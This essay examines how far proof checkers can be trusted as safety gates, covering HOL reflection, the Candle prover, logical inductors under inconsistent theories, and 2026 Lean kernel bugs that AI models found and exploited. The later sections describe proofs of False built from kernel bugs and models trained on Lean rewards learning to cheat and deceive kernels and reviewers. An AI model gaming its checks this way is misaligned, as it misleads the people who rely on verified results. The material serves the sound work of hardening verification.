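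Inner HOL cannot use the same assumption. Accepting inner proofs that assume *n* of these cardinals, each larger than the last, requires assuming *n* + 1 in outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar show how a system that replaces its own software could still use the principle repeatedly. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file.

Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for *t* updates. The system installs *v* only if it has a HOL proof that, for every *t*, Safe(*t*, *v*) holds if there are *t* nested inaccessible cardinals. Trusting this proof requires one more cardinal, but after the installation there is one fewer update to cover, so the next version can use the same rule. The number κ in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parametric polymorphism works the same way.

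Concluding that the system is safe for any number of updates requires assuming that, for every *t*, there are *t* nested inaccessible cardinals. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind, is more than enough to imply that this assumption is consistent.

A mistake about these cardinals would do limited damage, because they appear as conditions in particular theorems and not as axioms of HOL4. If a condition is contradictory, the theorems that include it are true but useless, and the rest of HOL4's theorems are unaffected. The guarantee for the operating system would also fail gradually. If four nested inaccessible cardinals exist but assuming a fifth leads to a contradiction, the original system would still be safe for four updates. After that, it might install an unsafe version whose proof relied on the contradiction. But if HOL itself is inconsistent, the system could accept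 an unsafe version at the first update.

Fallenstein and Kumar had implemented the reflection principle but not yet a system that modifies itself. They suggested using the principle in an extensible prover like Milawa. A new checker would then have to accept only true statements, but it could accept some that the old checker could not prove.

### Candle

Davis and Myreen expected a mainstream prover to be considerably harder to verify than Milawa. Seven years later, Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022) presented Candle, a version of HOL Light that they had verified down to machine code. It runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Candle uses this compiler to run users' commands, so the proof covers the compiler as well as the kernel. Their main theorem, proved in HOL4, is that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic.

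A fact counts as exported only if the kernel writes it to a special output channel. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains that a kernel command prints a theorem there along with its logical context, the axioms and definitions it depends on. A user's program could print "0 = 1" as ordinary text, but Candle's soundness theorem would not cover it. By default the kernel's output goes to the same place as ordinary text, so a proof gate that used Candle should send the two to separate places. This requires editing a C file and rebuilding CakeML.

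A theorem is valid if it is true in every interpretation that satisfies the axioms in its context. HOL Light lets users add axioms. If they add contradictory ones, no interpretation satisfies them all, so every statement is valid in that context. Candle could then export 0 = 1 without violating its soundness theorem. The printed context would at least let a reader notice the added axioms, and a gate could refuse any theorem whose context contains an axiom the engineers haven't approved. Milawa's kernel has no command for adding an arbitrary axiom.

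According to Fallenstein and Kumar, the soundness theorem for HOL's rules assumes a universe of sets that obeys some basic axioms of set theory. Showing that HOL's standard axioms have a model also requires assuming that this universe includes an infinite set. Such a universe can be proved to exist in ZFC, but not in HOL4 without further axioms. Candle's users also have to trust HOL4, the model of the processor, the C code that handles input and output, and the definition of validity.

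Candle's developers have since added a faster way to calculate within proofs. The CakeML project's publication list includes papers on this from 2023 and 2025, and an extended account of Candle from 2025. In Milawa, the running kernel checks the proof that a faster checker is safe. Candle's developers instead verify changes to the kernel in HOL4 before anyone runs the new version. The CakeML project's 2026 papers apply similar methods to other software, including compilers for Dafny and Scheme.

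If HOL is inconsistent, Candle can export false theorems even while following its rules correctly. HOL4 uses the same logic, so it could also prove that a faulty program was correct. But the existing HOL4 proof about Candle's code might well still hold, because most of it concerns how a compiler and a processor handle particular instructions, and that part may not need the axioms that caused the contradiction. Researchers could try to redo that part in a weaker theory. If they succeeded, they could keep the verified compiler and much of the kernel's code, and replace only the axioms and rules that had failed.

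## Logical inductors: probabilities for unproved statements

A proof gate treats each statement as either proved or not, so a contradiction in its axioms can turn any refusal into a permission. A reasoner with degrees of belief might fail more gradually. It could start 99% confident in a theory, act on what the theory proves, and become less confident if some of those claims turned out wrong.

Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about logic. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain about the digit before calculating it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with a weaker one that a computer can meet.

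### A market in sentences

Their method treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses 75% confidence. The definition has four parts:

- A deductive process releases finitely many sentences each day and never withdraws any. Usually it is a theorem prover for some theory, such as Peano arithmetic (PA).
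- A market is a program that gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1 each day.
- A plausible world, on a given day, is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything released so far true.
- A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell. Its trades must change continuously with the prices. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n.

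We assess a trader each day by adding its cash to the value of its shares in each world that is plausible that day. The trader exploits the market if these assessments, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose that a market always prices "setting 12 is safe for the first 1,000 steps" at 60 cents, and that the deductive process releases this sentence on day 10. A trader buys one share every day. Its lowest possible net worth is −$5.40, on day 9, when it has bought nine shares that are worthless in some plausible worlds. From day 10 each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 40 cents a day forever and exploits the market.

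Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. If the process releases "A or B", a trader that has bought ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has spent $5 on shares worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for any deductive process, by describing an algorithm:

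1. List all the efficient traders. On day n, use the first n.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down any trade that could push a copy's losses past its budget in some plausible world.
3. Combine the copies into one large trader, with smaller weights for larger budgets and for traders further down the list.
4. Search for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day in any world, plausible or not.

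Step 4 always succeeds because trades change continuously with prices. Suppose a rule raises a price whenever the combined trader buys and lowers it whenever the trader sells, keeping every price between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it cannot profit. The algorithm finds a close approximation to these prices by brute force.

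The combined trader therefore never gains more than $1 in total. If some efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would make unlimited gains, while all the other copies together could lose at most $2. The combined trader's gains would then be unlimited too, which contradicts the $1 limit.

Continuity also prevents paradoxes. A sentence can be equivalent to "this sentence's price on day n is below 50 cents". If traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any price of 50 cents or more, no price would be stable. Since they have to change their trades gradually as the price changes, a stable price exists, and it approaches 50 cents as n grows.

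An inductor can trust its own later prices in a way that Löb's theorem rules out for proofs. Roughly, today's price of a statement, conditional on its later price being above 95 cents, is at least about 95 cents. The condition has to take effect gradually around 95 cents, because a sharp cut-off would bring back the paradoxical sentences.

### Prices for consistency statements

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved three results about consistency, assuming that the deductive process reveals a consistent theory with enough arithmetic to describe computations. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows.

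- The price on day n of "this theory has no contradiction within f(n) symbols" approaches $1.
- The same is true for any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even a stronger one. An inductor for PA can become confident in this way about ZFC.
- If an efficient program can list a series of inconsistent theories, the price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches $1.

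All three follow from a more general theorem. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if the prover won't reach it for centuries. Otherwise a trader could keep buying underpriced theorems and waiting for the proofs. The statements here are all theorems because a finite calculation confirms each one.

The first two results are weak, since a program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would satisfy them too. The third is harder. Let the nth theory be PA plus the false axiom that a certain program never halts, where the program actually halts after an enormous number of steps that grows with n. The contradictions soon become far too long to find, but the inductor learns the pattern and assigns a low probability to each new theory's consistency on time. This doesn't help much with a single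 theory such as ZFC. If ZFC is inconsistent, the theorem guarantees only that the inductor will eventually assign a low probability to its consistency, which the simple program would also do.

The unrestricted statement "S is consistent" behaves differently. The table applies when the inductor's own theory proves only truths and f grows without limit.

| Statement | Price if S is consistent | Price if S is inconsistent |
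|---|---|---|
| "S has no contradiction within f(n) symbols", on day n | Approaches $1 | Approaches $0 |
| "S is consistent" | Approaches $1 if the inductor's theory proves it, and otherwise settles strictly between $0 and $1 | Approaches $0 |

The probability that an inductor for PA assigns to PA's consistency therefore converges to a value below 1, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. That value need not be high, and it could be well below the 0.995 that one mathematician suggested after Nelson's failed proof.

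The bounded statement is still useful to a gate. Suppose theory T has no contradiction within a trillion symbols, and the gate accepts a billion-symbol proof of Safe(*a*). A run that reached an unsafe state would contradict this proof, so writing out the run must take nearly a trillion symbols. All shorter runs are therefore safe, though T might be wrong about longer ones.

### How long the proofs have to be

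The bounds given earlier for PA hold for a large class of theories. For each such theory T, the shortest proof in T that no contradiction can be derived from T in n or fewer symbols has length at least n^ε, for some fixed ε above 0, and at most a polynomial in n. A proof that checked every string of up to n symbols would be far longer, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. The polynomial-length proofs use truth definitions, as do PA's proofs that its fragments are consistent.

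Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák found the lower bound. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that the argument adapts Gödel's, using a sentence which states that it has no proof of at most n symbols. The bound also implies Gödel's second theorem. If T proved "for every n, T has no proof of a contradiction using at most n symbols", it could prove the statement for any particular n by substituting that number. Writing down n takes only about log n symbols, so for large n the proof would be shorter than the bound allows.

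*Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) gives a more exact form of Pudlák's conjecture that a weaker theory needs much longer proofs: T has no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded statements about the theory T plus the axiom "T is consistent". *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) gives a reason to take the conjecture seriously. If every theory had short proofs of this kind, every theory would also have short proofs of the bounded statements about the theory reached by adding such consistency axioms any fixed number of times. Short certificates for one level of the tower in the previous cases would thus give short certificates for a hundred levels.

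An inductor does not have to write these proofs. If ε were a half, a proof in T that T has no contradiction within 10¹⁰⁰ symbols would need at least about 10⁵⁰ symbols, but an inductor could give the statement a probability near 1 long before it could write that many. That probability is only a learned expectation, though. Chow notes that a feasible proof of the statement from principles accepted by someone who doubts T would presumably show them that searching for a contradiction is pointless.

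### When the deductive process releases a contradiction

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes the deductive process as a theorem prover for "some trusted logical theory". The results about learning assume that this theory is consistent. We can work out what happens if it is inconsistent from the definition of exploitation. Suppose the process releases P on day 40 and not-P on day 90.

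1. The process never withdraws a sentence, so from day 90 onwards both P and not-P count as released.
2. A plausible world would have to make both true while respecting "not". No world does, so none is plausible from day 90 onwards.
3. The definition assesses a trader only in plausible worlds, so every assessment comes from the first 89 days.
4. By any of those days the trader has exchanged a finite number of shares, each worth between $0 and $1. Its assessments that day therefore have an upper limit, and so do all 89 days of assessments together.
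5. No trader can exploit the market, whatever the prices are. Every market is a logical inductor.

This includes a market that always charges $1 for "setting *b* is safe", where *b* bursts the tank. Releasing "P or Q", not-P and not-Q has the same effect as releasing a direct contradiction. If a first-order theory is inconsistent, a process that reveals all of it must eventually release a set of statements that contradict each other in one of these ways.

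The criterion is very hard to meet when the theory is consistent. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* reports that no fixed set of prices meets it, not even the final prices that an inductor approaches. Once the theory has proved a contradiction, any prices meet the criterion. This resembles explosion, except that an inconsistent theory proves Safe(*b*), while the criterion only permits a high price for it.

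Before day 90, the algorithm sets the same prices as it would for a consistent process that had released the same sentences. On day 90, step 2 has to scale each trade by the smallest factor that any plausible world requires, but no plausible worlds remain to supply one. If the programmer treats the missing factor as 1, the traders keep trading without budgets, and no theorem constrains the resulting prices. If the programmer cancels all trades instead, the algorithm's pricing rule gives every sentence a price of $0. A gate that required a high price for Safe(*a*) would then refuse every setting.

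The second choice is clearly better for the plant. It also requires little extra work, because step 2 already checks which worlds are plausible and can raise an alarm when none are left. But the gate then has no fallback, since a price of $0 for everything doesn't help engineers choose a setting.

### A weak theory that reports on stronger ones

A designer can reduce this risk by building the inductor on a weak theory, such as Robinson's arithmetic, Q. When a separate prover finds a proof of P in ZFC, the deductive process releases "ZFC proves P" but not P itself. That report is only about a finite string of symbols, and Q can verify it by calculation. If ZFC were inconsistent, the process might release both "ZFC proves Safe(*b*)" and "ZFC proves not-Safe(*b*)". Both reports would be true, so plausible worlds would remain and the theorems about logical inductors would still apply.

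The inductor can then learn how far to trust ZFC from statements that Q eventually settles, such as "setting *a* is safe for the first 1,000 steps". If an efficient program lists many such statements that ZFC proves, and they all turn out to be true, their prices approach $1 before the calculations that settle them are finished. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

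If only 70% turned out to be true, and no efficient method could pick out the true ones, the prices would approach 70 cents. A proof gate can't lose confidence gradually like this. Trust can also vary between theories, so if ZFC with large cardinals proves some false statements, the prices of statements that PA proves need not fall.

Another option is to use prices conditional on ZFC's axioms. The price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, capped at $1, or simply $1 if the price of B is $0. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original theory with B added. If B is contradictory, though, any prices would satisfy the criterion for that enlarged theory. Once the price of B reaches exactly $0, every statement costs $1 given B. This explosion affects only the conditional prices, so the designer can still use the unconditional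 ones.

### What this costs

The main loss from building the inductor on Q instead of ZFC is confidence in universal statements such as Safe(*a*). If ZFC proves Safe(*a*), its price approaches $1 in an inductor built directly on ZFC, but in one built on Q it stays below some value less than $1 unless Q proves it too. Checking more cases doesn't fix this, because no computable reasoner that is coherent in the limit can approach certainty in every true universal statement as it sees more examples.

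Logical inductors handle bounded safety claims better. If no input ever makes setting *a* unsafe, the price on day n of "*a* is safe for every input and number of steps up to f(n)" approaches $1. A controller could act on such a claim and renew it before the period it covers ended, but it would have no permanent guarantee.

It also would not know when to start trusting the prices. No computable function can take any theorem and any margin, such as one cent, and give a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of a dollar. Such a function would let a program decide whether a statement is provable. The program would search for a proof while also looking for a price that was too low after the day given for some margin, and one of the two searches would always succeed.

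The criterion also allows errors on any finite number of days. We could set every price on day 23 to $0, or the price of Safe(*b*) to $1, and the market would still be a logical inductor. This may not matter much to a mathematician who can change their mind later, but better prices on day 24 don't help a controller that bursts a tank on day 23. How a gate should use such probabilities in its decisions is therefore a separate problem.

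Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend the algorithm for practical use. It is extremely slow, and there is no obvious way to focus it on a particular question, such as whether the one setting the plant needs today is safe. They suggested that simpler markets, with very fast traders and a limited subject, might work well in practice, but had not tested this.

### Bounded traders in later work

*Math for AI safety* (2026) applies logical inductors to programs that, like DupocBot, cooperate only if they find a proof that their opponent will. Such a program could use the probability that a logical inductor assigns to "my opponent cooperates" while it is still searching for a proof.

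*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses limited traders to measure how coherent a language model's beliefs are. It takes a finite set of ordinary statements with known logical relations and treats the model's probability of answering "yes" to each as a price. To be coherent, the prices must fit some probability distribution over the consistent worlds and stay the same when someone rephrases the question. A model's incoherence is the largest profit a trader with a limited stake can guarantee in every consistent world.

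If the stated relations between the sentences contradicted one another, there would be no consistent worlds here either. But every model would then fail the coherence test, because there would be no probability distribution for the prices to fit. This is the opposite of the effect in logical induction, and it would make the mistake much easier to notice.

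## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture and the proof-checker bugs of 2026

A bug in a proof checker can make every statement provable even when the axioms are consistent. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that exploited such a bug in the Lean proof assistant. By then many people relied on Lean to check AI-written mathematics. In an overview published that June, Lean (2026) counted more than 250,000 installations. Over the few weeks after the "disproof", researchers using AI models found several more bugs, including one that two separately written checkers shared.

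### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a proposition as the type of its proofs, as Martin-Löf's theory does. When a user writes a proof, a program called the elaborator expands it into a complete formal object, the proof term. The kernel then checks that this term has the type that the theorem states. Mistakes in the elaborator should not cause Lean to accept an invalid proof, because the kernel checks the elaborator's output.

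Users can change almost everything about Lean's elaborator by writing metaprograms, which run while Lean processes a file and can define new notation, search for proofs or pass definitions directly to the kernel. A malicious metaprogram could change what the word "theorem" does. Metaprograms can also read and write files, so one could tamper with the copy of Lean on the machine.

External checkers recheck the finished terms. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, comes with an unfinished proof that its code follows a formal definition of Lean's type theory. Lean also hosts the Kernel Arena, a site where anyone can submit a kernel for testing. According to the June overview, the site exists because a disagreement between independent kernels reveals a bug that neither would catch alone.

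Comparator is a tool for checking proofs whose author may be dishonest. The user writes a trusted file that contains the theorem's statement. Comparator builds the untrusted solution inside a sandbox, exports the result as plain data, and compares it with the trusted file to check that the solution proves the same statement and uses only permitted axioms. A kernel then checks the exported proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) explains that the exported file contains no code to run, so the solution's metaprograms cannot interfere with the verdict. In the chemical plant, the engineers would write Safe(*a*) in the trusted file, and the gate would open only if Comparator accepted the controller's proof.

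### The disproof and the fix

The Collatz procedure takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive searches have found no exception.

On 25 July, Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. (Kumar had worked on the verified prover Candle and, with Fallenstein, on reflection for HOL.) On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, which no consistent theory can prove, and reported the bug. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, recounts that Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour. Joachim Breitner, who works at the organisation that develops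 Lean, reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day.

The bug affected how Lean's kernel checked nested type definitions. A user can define a tree, for example, as a node with a list of smaller trees, which is nested because "tree" appears inside "list of trees". The kernel translates a nested definition into a simpler form before checking it. The translation sometimes dropped part of the definition, so the kernel never checked that part and could accept an ill-formed definition that led to a proof of False. De Moura, who created Lean, stresses that the mistake was in the program and not in the type theory, whose rules forbid the definition.

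Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That checker performed the check missing from Lean's kernel, but it had an unrelated bug in which it failed to verify one of the names in another kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof combined the two bugs by putting something the old nanoda would accept in the part that Lean's kernel left unchecked. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

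Running lean4lean would not have helped either. Its code for these type definitions was translated from the official kernel's, so it had the same bug. Carneiro's correctness proof did not yet cover this part of the program, but de Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the mistake.

### How far the damage spread

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), a copy of the public vulnerability record, lists every Lean release before 4.32.2 as affected by the bug and rates its severity 6.8 out of 10. The proof of False used no axioms, so Lean's list of the axioms behind a theorem would have shown nothing unusual. Comparator did not stop the proof either, because the ill-formed definition survived the export as plain data and the kernel that checked the exported file made the same mistake.

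The bug seems to have done little practical damage. The elaborator checks the part that the kernel missed, so anyone who wrote such a definition in an ordinary proof would have seen an error message. Only a metaprogram that passed the definition directly to the kernel could exploit the bug. People who had used Lean honestly therefore had little reason to doubt their theorems, and they could recheck their stored proofs with the corrected kernel to make sure.

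Running the plant simulation can expose a false safety theorem, but there was no similar test for the Collatz "disproof". It implies that some number never reaches 1, and no finite calculation can refute that unless the proof names the number. Reviewers therefore had to find the fault in the proof itself. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that anyone who examined the proof, including Claude, could easily see that it was a cheat.

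Rechecking proofs with a corrected kernel would not help if the type theory were contradictory. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, credit Werner and Carneiro with showing that Lean's theory is consistent exactly when ZFC is consistent with axioms for infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. They prove that the two systems also have the same theorems in the language of second-order arithmetic, which is more than enough to express Safe(*a*). If these axioms led to a contradiction, Lean could prove every setting safe, and even bug-free kernels would accept the proofs. If kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug, but if they all accept a proof of False, the fault could be in the kernels or in the axioms.

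### More bugs, mostly found with AI

Stérin (2026) had tested several checkers in March by having Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of False. The model found seven in Rocq (the new name for Coq), two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel, though one was found there soon afterward. These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the systems, because the model had more expert help with some than with others.

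On 22 July, three days before Kumar published the "disproof", Lean released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator, which keeps the untrusted code separate from the final check.

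After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity, and they found more bugs. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) separate the bugs that only a program in the same process could exploit from those that also affected proofs sent through Comparator. At least two bugs, including the Collatz bug, were in the second group and could affect users who did not also run an external checker. Version 4.33.1 included further fixes, and its notes (2026) describe how other kernels handled several of the bugs.

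| Fixed in | Fault | How other checkers did |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.2, 28 July | An unchecked part of nested type definitions | An old nanoda accepted the proof because of its own bug, and lean4lean had the same fault |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | Further mistakes found with OpenAI's cybersecurity model | nanoda caught all of them |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Stored comparisons that changed the results of later ones | nanoda caught both known exploits |
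| 4.33.1 | A test for propositions that could answer "no" instead of reporting an error | nanoda accepted the false proof, but lean4lean probably does not have the fault |
| 4.33.1 | A memory counter that could overflow | nanoda does not use the affected software |
| 4.33.1 | Errors in old versions of an arithmetic library | Kernels that do not use the library would catch a resulting false proof |

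The fault in the stored comparisons came from a shortcut in how the kernel checks whether two expressions are equal by definition, which it has to do often. The check sometimes misses an equality but never reports a false one. To save time, the kernel stored its positive results and linked them together. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it also treated A and C as equal, even if a direct comparison would have failed.

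Every such equality was correct, but the result of a comparison now depended on which comparisons the kernel had already made. Two parts of a single definition could therefore rely on different results and not fit together. Selsam reported the fault using OpenAI's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then used it to produce two different proofs of False. The fix stores each result separately instead of linking them.

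The kernel tests whether an expression is a proposition because it applies stricter rules to proofs than to data. When it could not simplify the expression's type far enough to tell, the test returned "no" and the kernel continued instead of rejecting the expression. This let it skip a restriction that keeps the theory consistent. The first repair missed a second copy of the faulty test elsewhere in the kernel. nanoda accepted the same false proof, so an up-to-date second checker would have given no protection in this case.

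The August release also added protections that don't depend on knowing about a particular bug. The kernel now checks that the rules it generates for a new type fit together, whereas it previously used them without checking. By default, it also rejects numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes. Very few proofs need numbers that large, and the limit keeps numbers within the range that the arithmetic library routinely handles.

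Other parts of Lean can also make a false theorem look proved. The security company Trail of Bits found a bug in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of text while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company emphasised that this was not a kernel soundness bug. A proof gate should therefore rely on a separate program that has not run the prover's code, and ignore what the original program displays.

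### More checkers or a smaller kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who created the Isabelle prover, thinks Lean's kernel contains too much. In Isabelle, HOL Light and HOL4, only a few basic rules can create a theorem. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) explains that these systems use code outside the kernel to build recursive data types and functions from simpler axioms. Paulson admits that this is hard work, "like breaking rocks", but a mistake in that code can make a construction fail and cannot produce a false theorem. Lean and Rocq instead build much of this machinery into their kernels, and several Rocq bugs arose there too.

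He also doubts the value of storing complete proofs for other programs to check, and compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding that the spare doesn't work either. Such proofs take up a lot of memory, and he knew of no independent checker that had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

De Moura's postmortem, which appeared two days later, gives a partial answer. nanoda had caught all the additional bugs that Selsam found, so an engineer who ran both programs would have been protected from them without knowing about them. But Selsam's AI model had found the bugs, so Paulson could still say that no independent checker had led anyone to discover one. De Moura also points out that the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

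De Moura also considers stored proofs an advantage, because they let the kernel run separately from the program that wrote them. Some people had suggested restricting metaprograms so they could not send bad definitions to the kernel. He rejected this, since an attacker could write Lean's compiled files directly or modify memory. The kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

A second checker is more useful when bad proofs are accidental. Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one proof in a million, independently of the other. An accidental error would then get past both about once in a trillion proofs. A model searching for a proof that both will wrongly accept is much more likely to succeed, because it can look for a bug in each kernel and try to exploit both in one proof. Kumar's proof exploited a bug in each of two kernels this way. Two kernels may also share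 a bug, because one reuses the other's code or their programmers made the same mistake.

A small kernel gives an attacker less code to search for bugs, but it can still contain them. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had some, though he thinks they are few. For users who mainly want soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or, best of all, Candle. Moving to one of these would be difficult for people who have written millions of lines in Lean.

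Lean's developers have since worked on both approaches. Breitner built lean-inductive-models, a step towards translating Lean's complicated type definitions into simpler ones that a verified kernel for a simpler theory could check. The tool also caught the two exploits based on stored comparisons. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Arthur Adjedj is revising the official kernel and working on simpler ones. Version 4.35 added a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. The command's strictest setting runs four additional kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, and two new ones with machine-checked correctness proofs, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption, which might otherwise lead to a wrong answer without warning.

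A gate that used this setting could refuse any action on which the kernels disagreed. A false proof would then have to pass every kernel, but a bug that made one kernel reject valid proofs could block a safe action. Blocking a safe action is usually less harmful to the plant than allowing an unsafe one, unless the controller urgently needs the blocked action. De Moura writes that external checking does not yet scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines, because the kernels cannot recheck only the parts that have changed.

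### A wager on human scrutiny

If every automatic check fails, people may still notice that a proof is wrong. In September 2026, the authors of *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, who call themselves Max and Thomas, bet $256 on how reliably this would happen. Max has about eight years of experience with formal methods, and Thomas writes and reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematical library. Max wins if all of the following happen within a year:

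- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that attracts attention, for example because it claims to settle a significant question.
- The proof passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it on Zulip, the Lean community's forum.
- It takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof is flawed, either because it exploits a weakness in Lean or because its formal statement subtly differs from the intended one.

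Max expects companies to train models with reinforcement learning on Lean proofs, rewarding them whenever Lean accepts a proof. Models trained this way often learn to cheat, and he sees no reason Lean would be an exception. A model that learned to deceive both the kernel and its monitors might also be able to deceive people. He thinks some of this may already have happened, because it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by looking for them or whether some came up when a model cheated during training.

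Breitner has said he has not seen an agent exploit such a bug without being asked to. This is some evidence against Max's suspicion, since Breitner works on Lean's kernels and reviews their fixes. But he could easily have missed a successful case, because the false theorem would have looked like any other accepted result.

Thomas also expects AI models to find more bugs and use them to cheat, but he thinks experts would notice quickly. An ill-formed definition that gets past the kernel may still cause errors in other tools. For instance, writing out the definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code and giving it back to Lean produces an error. Programmers can automate this test for every definition in a project. They can also safely examine the exported file in a fresh copy of Lean, because the file contains no code to run. Metaprograms that interfere with Lean's normal behaviour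 have to use a few distinctive commands, which are often easy to find with a text search.

These are good reasons to expect that experts who suspected a bug in Lean would find it. They apply less well to a misstated theorem, which the kernel correctly accepts and which may look normal under every such test. Thomas says his analysis is weak on this point. The bet also covers misstatements, so Max could win even if nobody found another bug in Lean.

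The Collatz proof is not a strong precedent for Max. Gopinathan isolated the bug three days after Kumar published the proof, but the bet depends on how long people take to see that a proof is wrong. Reviewers could see that much more easily than they could isolate the bug. A model trying to deceive them would probably hide the trick better, for example by spreading it over millions of lines.

It also matters whether people examine the proofs at all. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, argues that AI-written Lean code can provide important evidence for a theorem, but only after further tests. As of mid-November, nobody had run those tests systematically on OpenAI's papers.

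Even if Thomas won the bet, a review that took a day would come too late for an unattended gate. The engineers could make the controller wait for a review before it used a new kind of proof, but then it could not respond quickly to situations they had not prepared for.

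## How the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part 1/2. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the release consisted of a four-page note and source code for Lean, with no paper. The code has 17 million lines in 175,187 files, called modules in Lean. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

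Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published a list of questions on Xena for anyone judging a proof of this kind:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

People have to check whether the statement is the intended one, because a program cannot tell what a mathematician meant. Programs can do most of the other checks, but they have to allow for an author who cheats. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It classifies all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, regardless of intent, and recommends checking them with Comparator.

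### The statement

Buzzard gives a two-line Lean statement that is false, though it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive integers and n is at least 3. The Lean statement is about natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. It still compiles, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile.

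If the axioms are consistent, people will notice a mistake like this when nobody can prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof will pass every check. The code may also omit a paper's main theorem, as it did for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code in October. OpenAI had never claimed that the code for those papers stated the main theorem.

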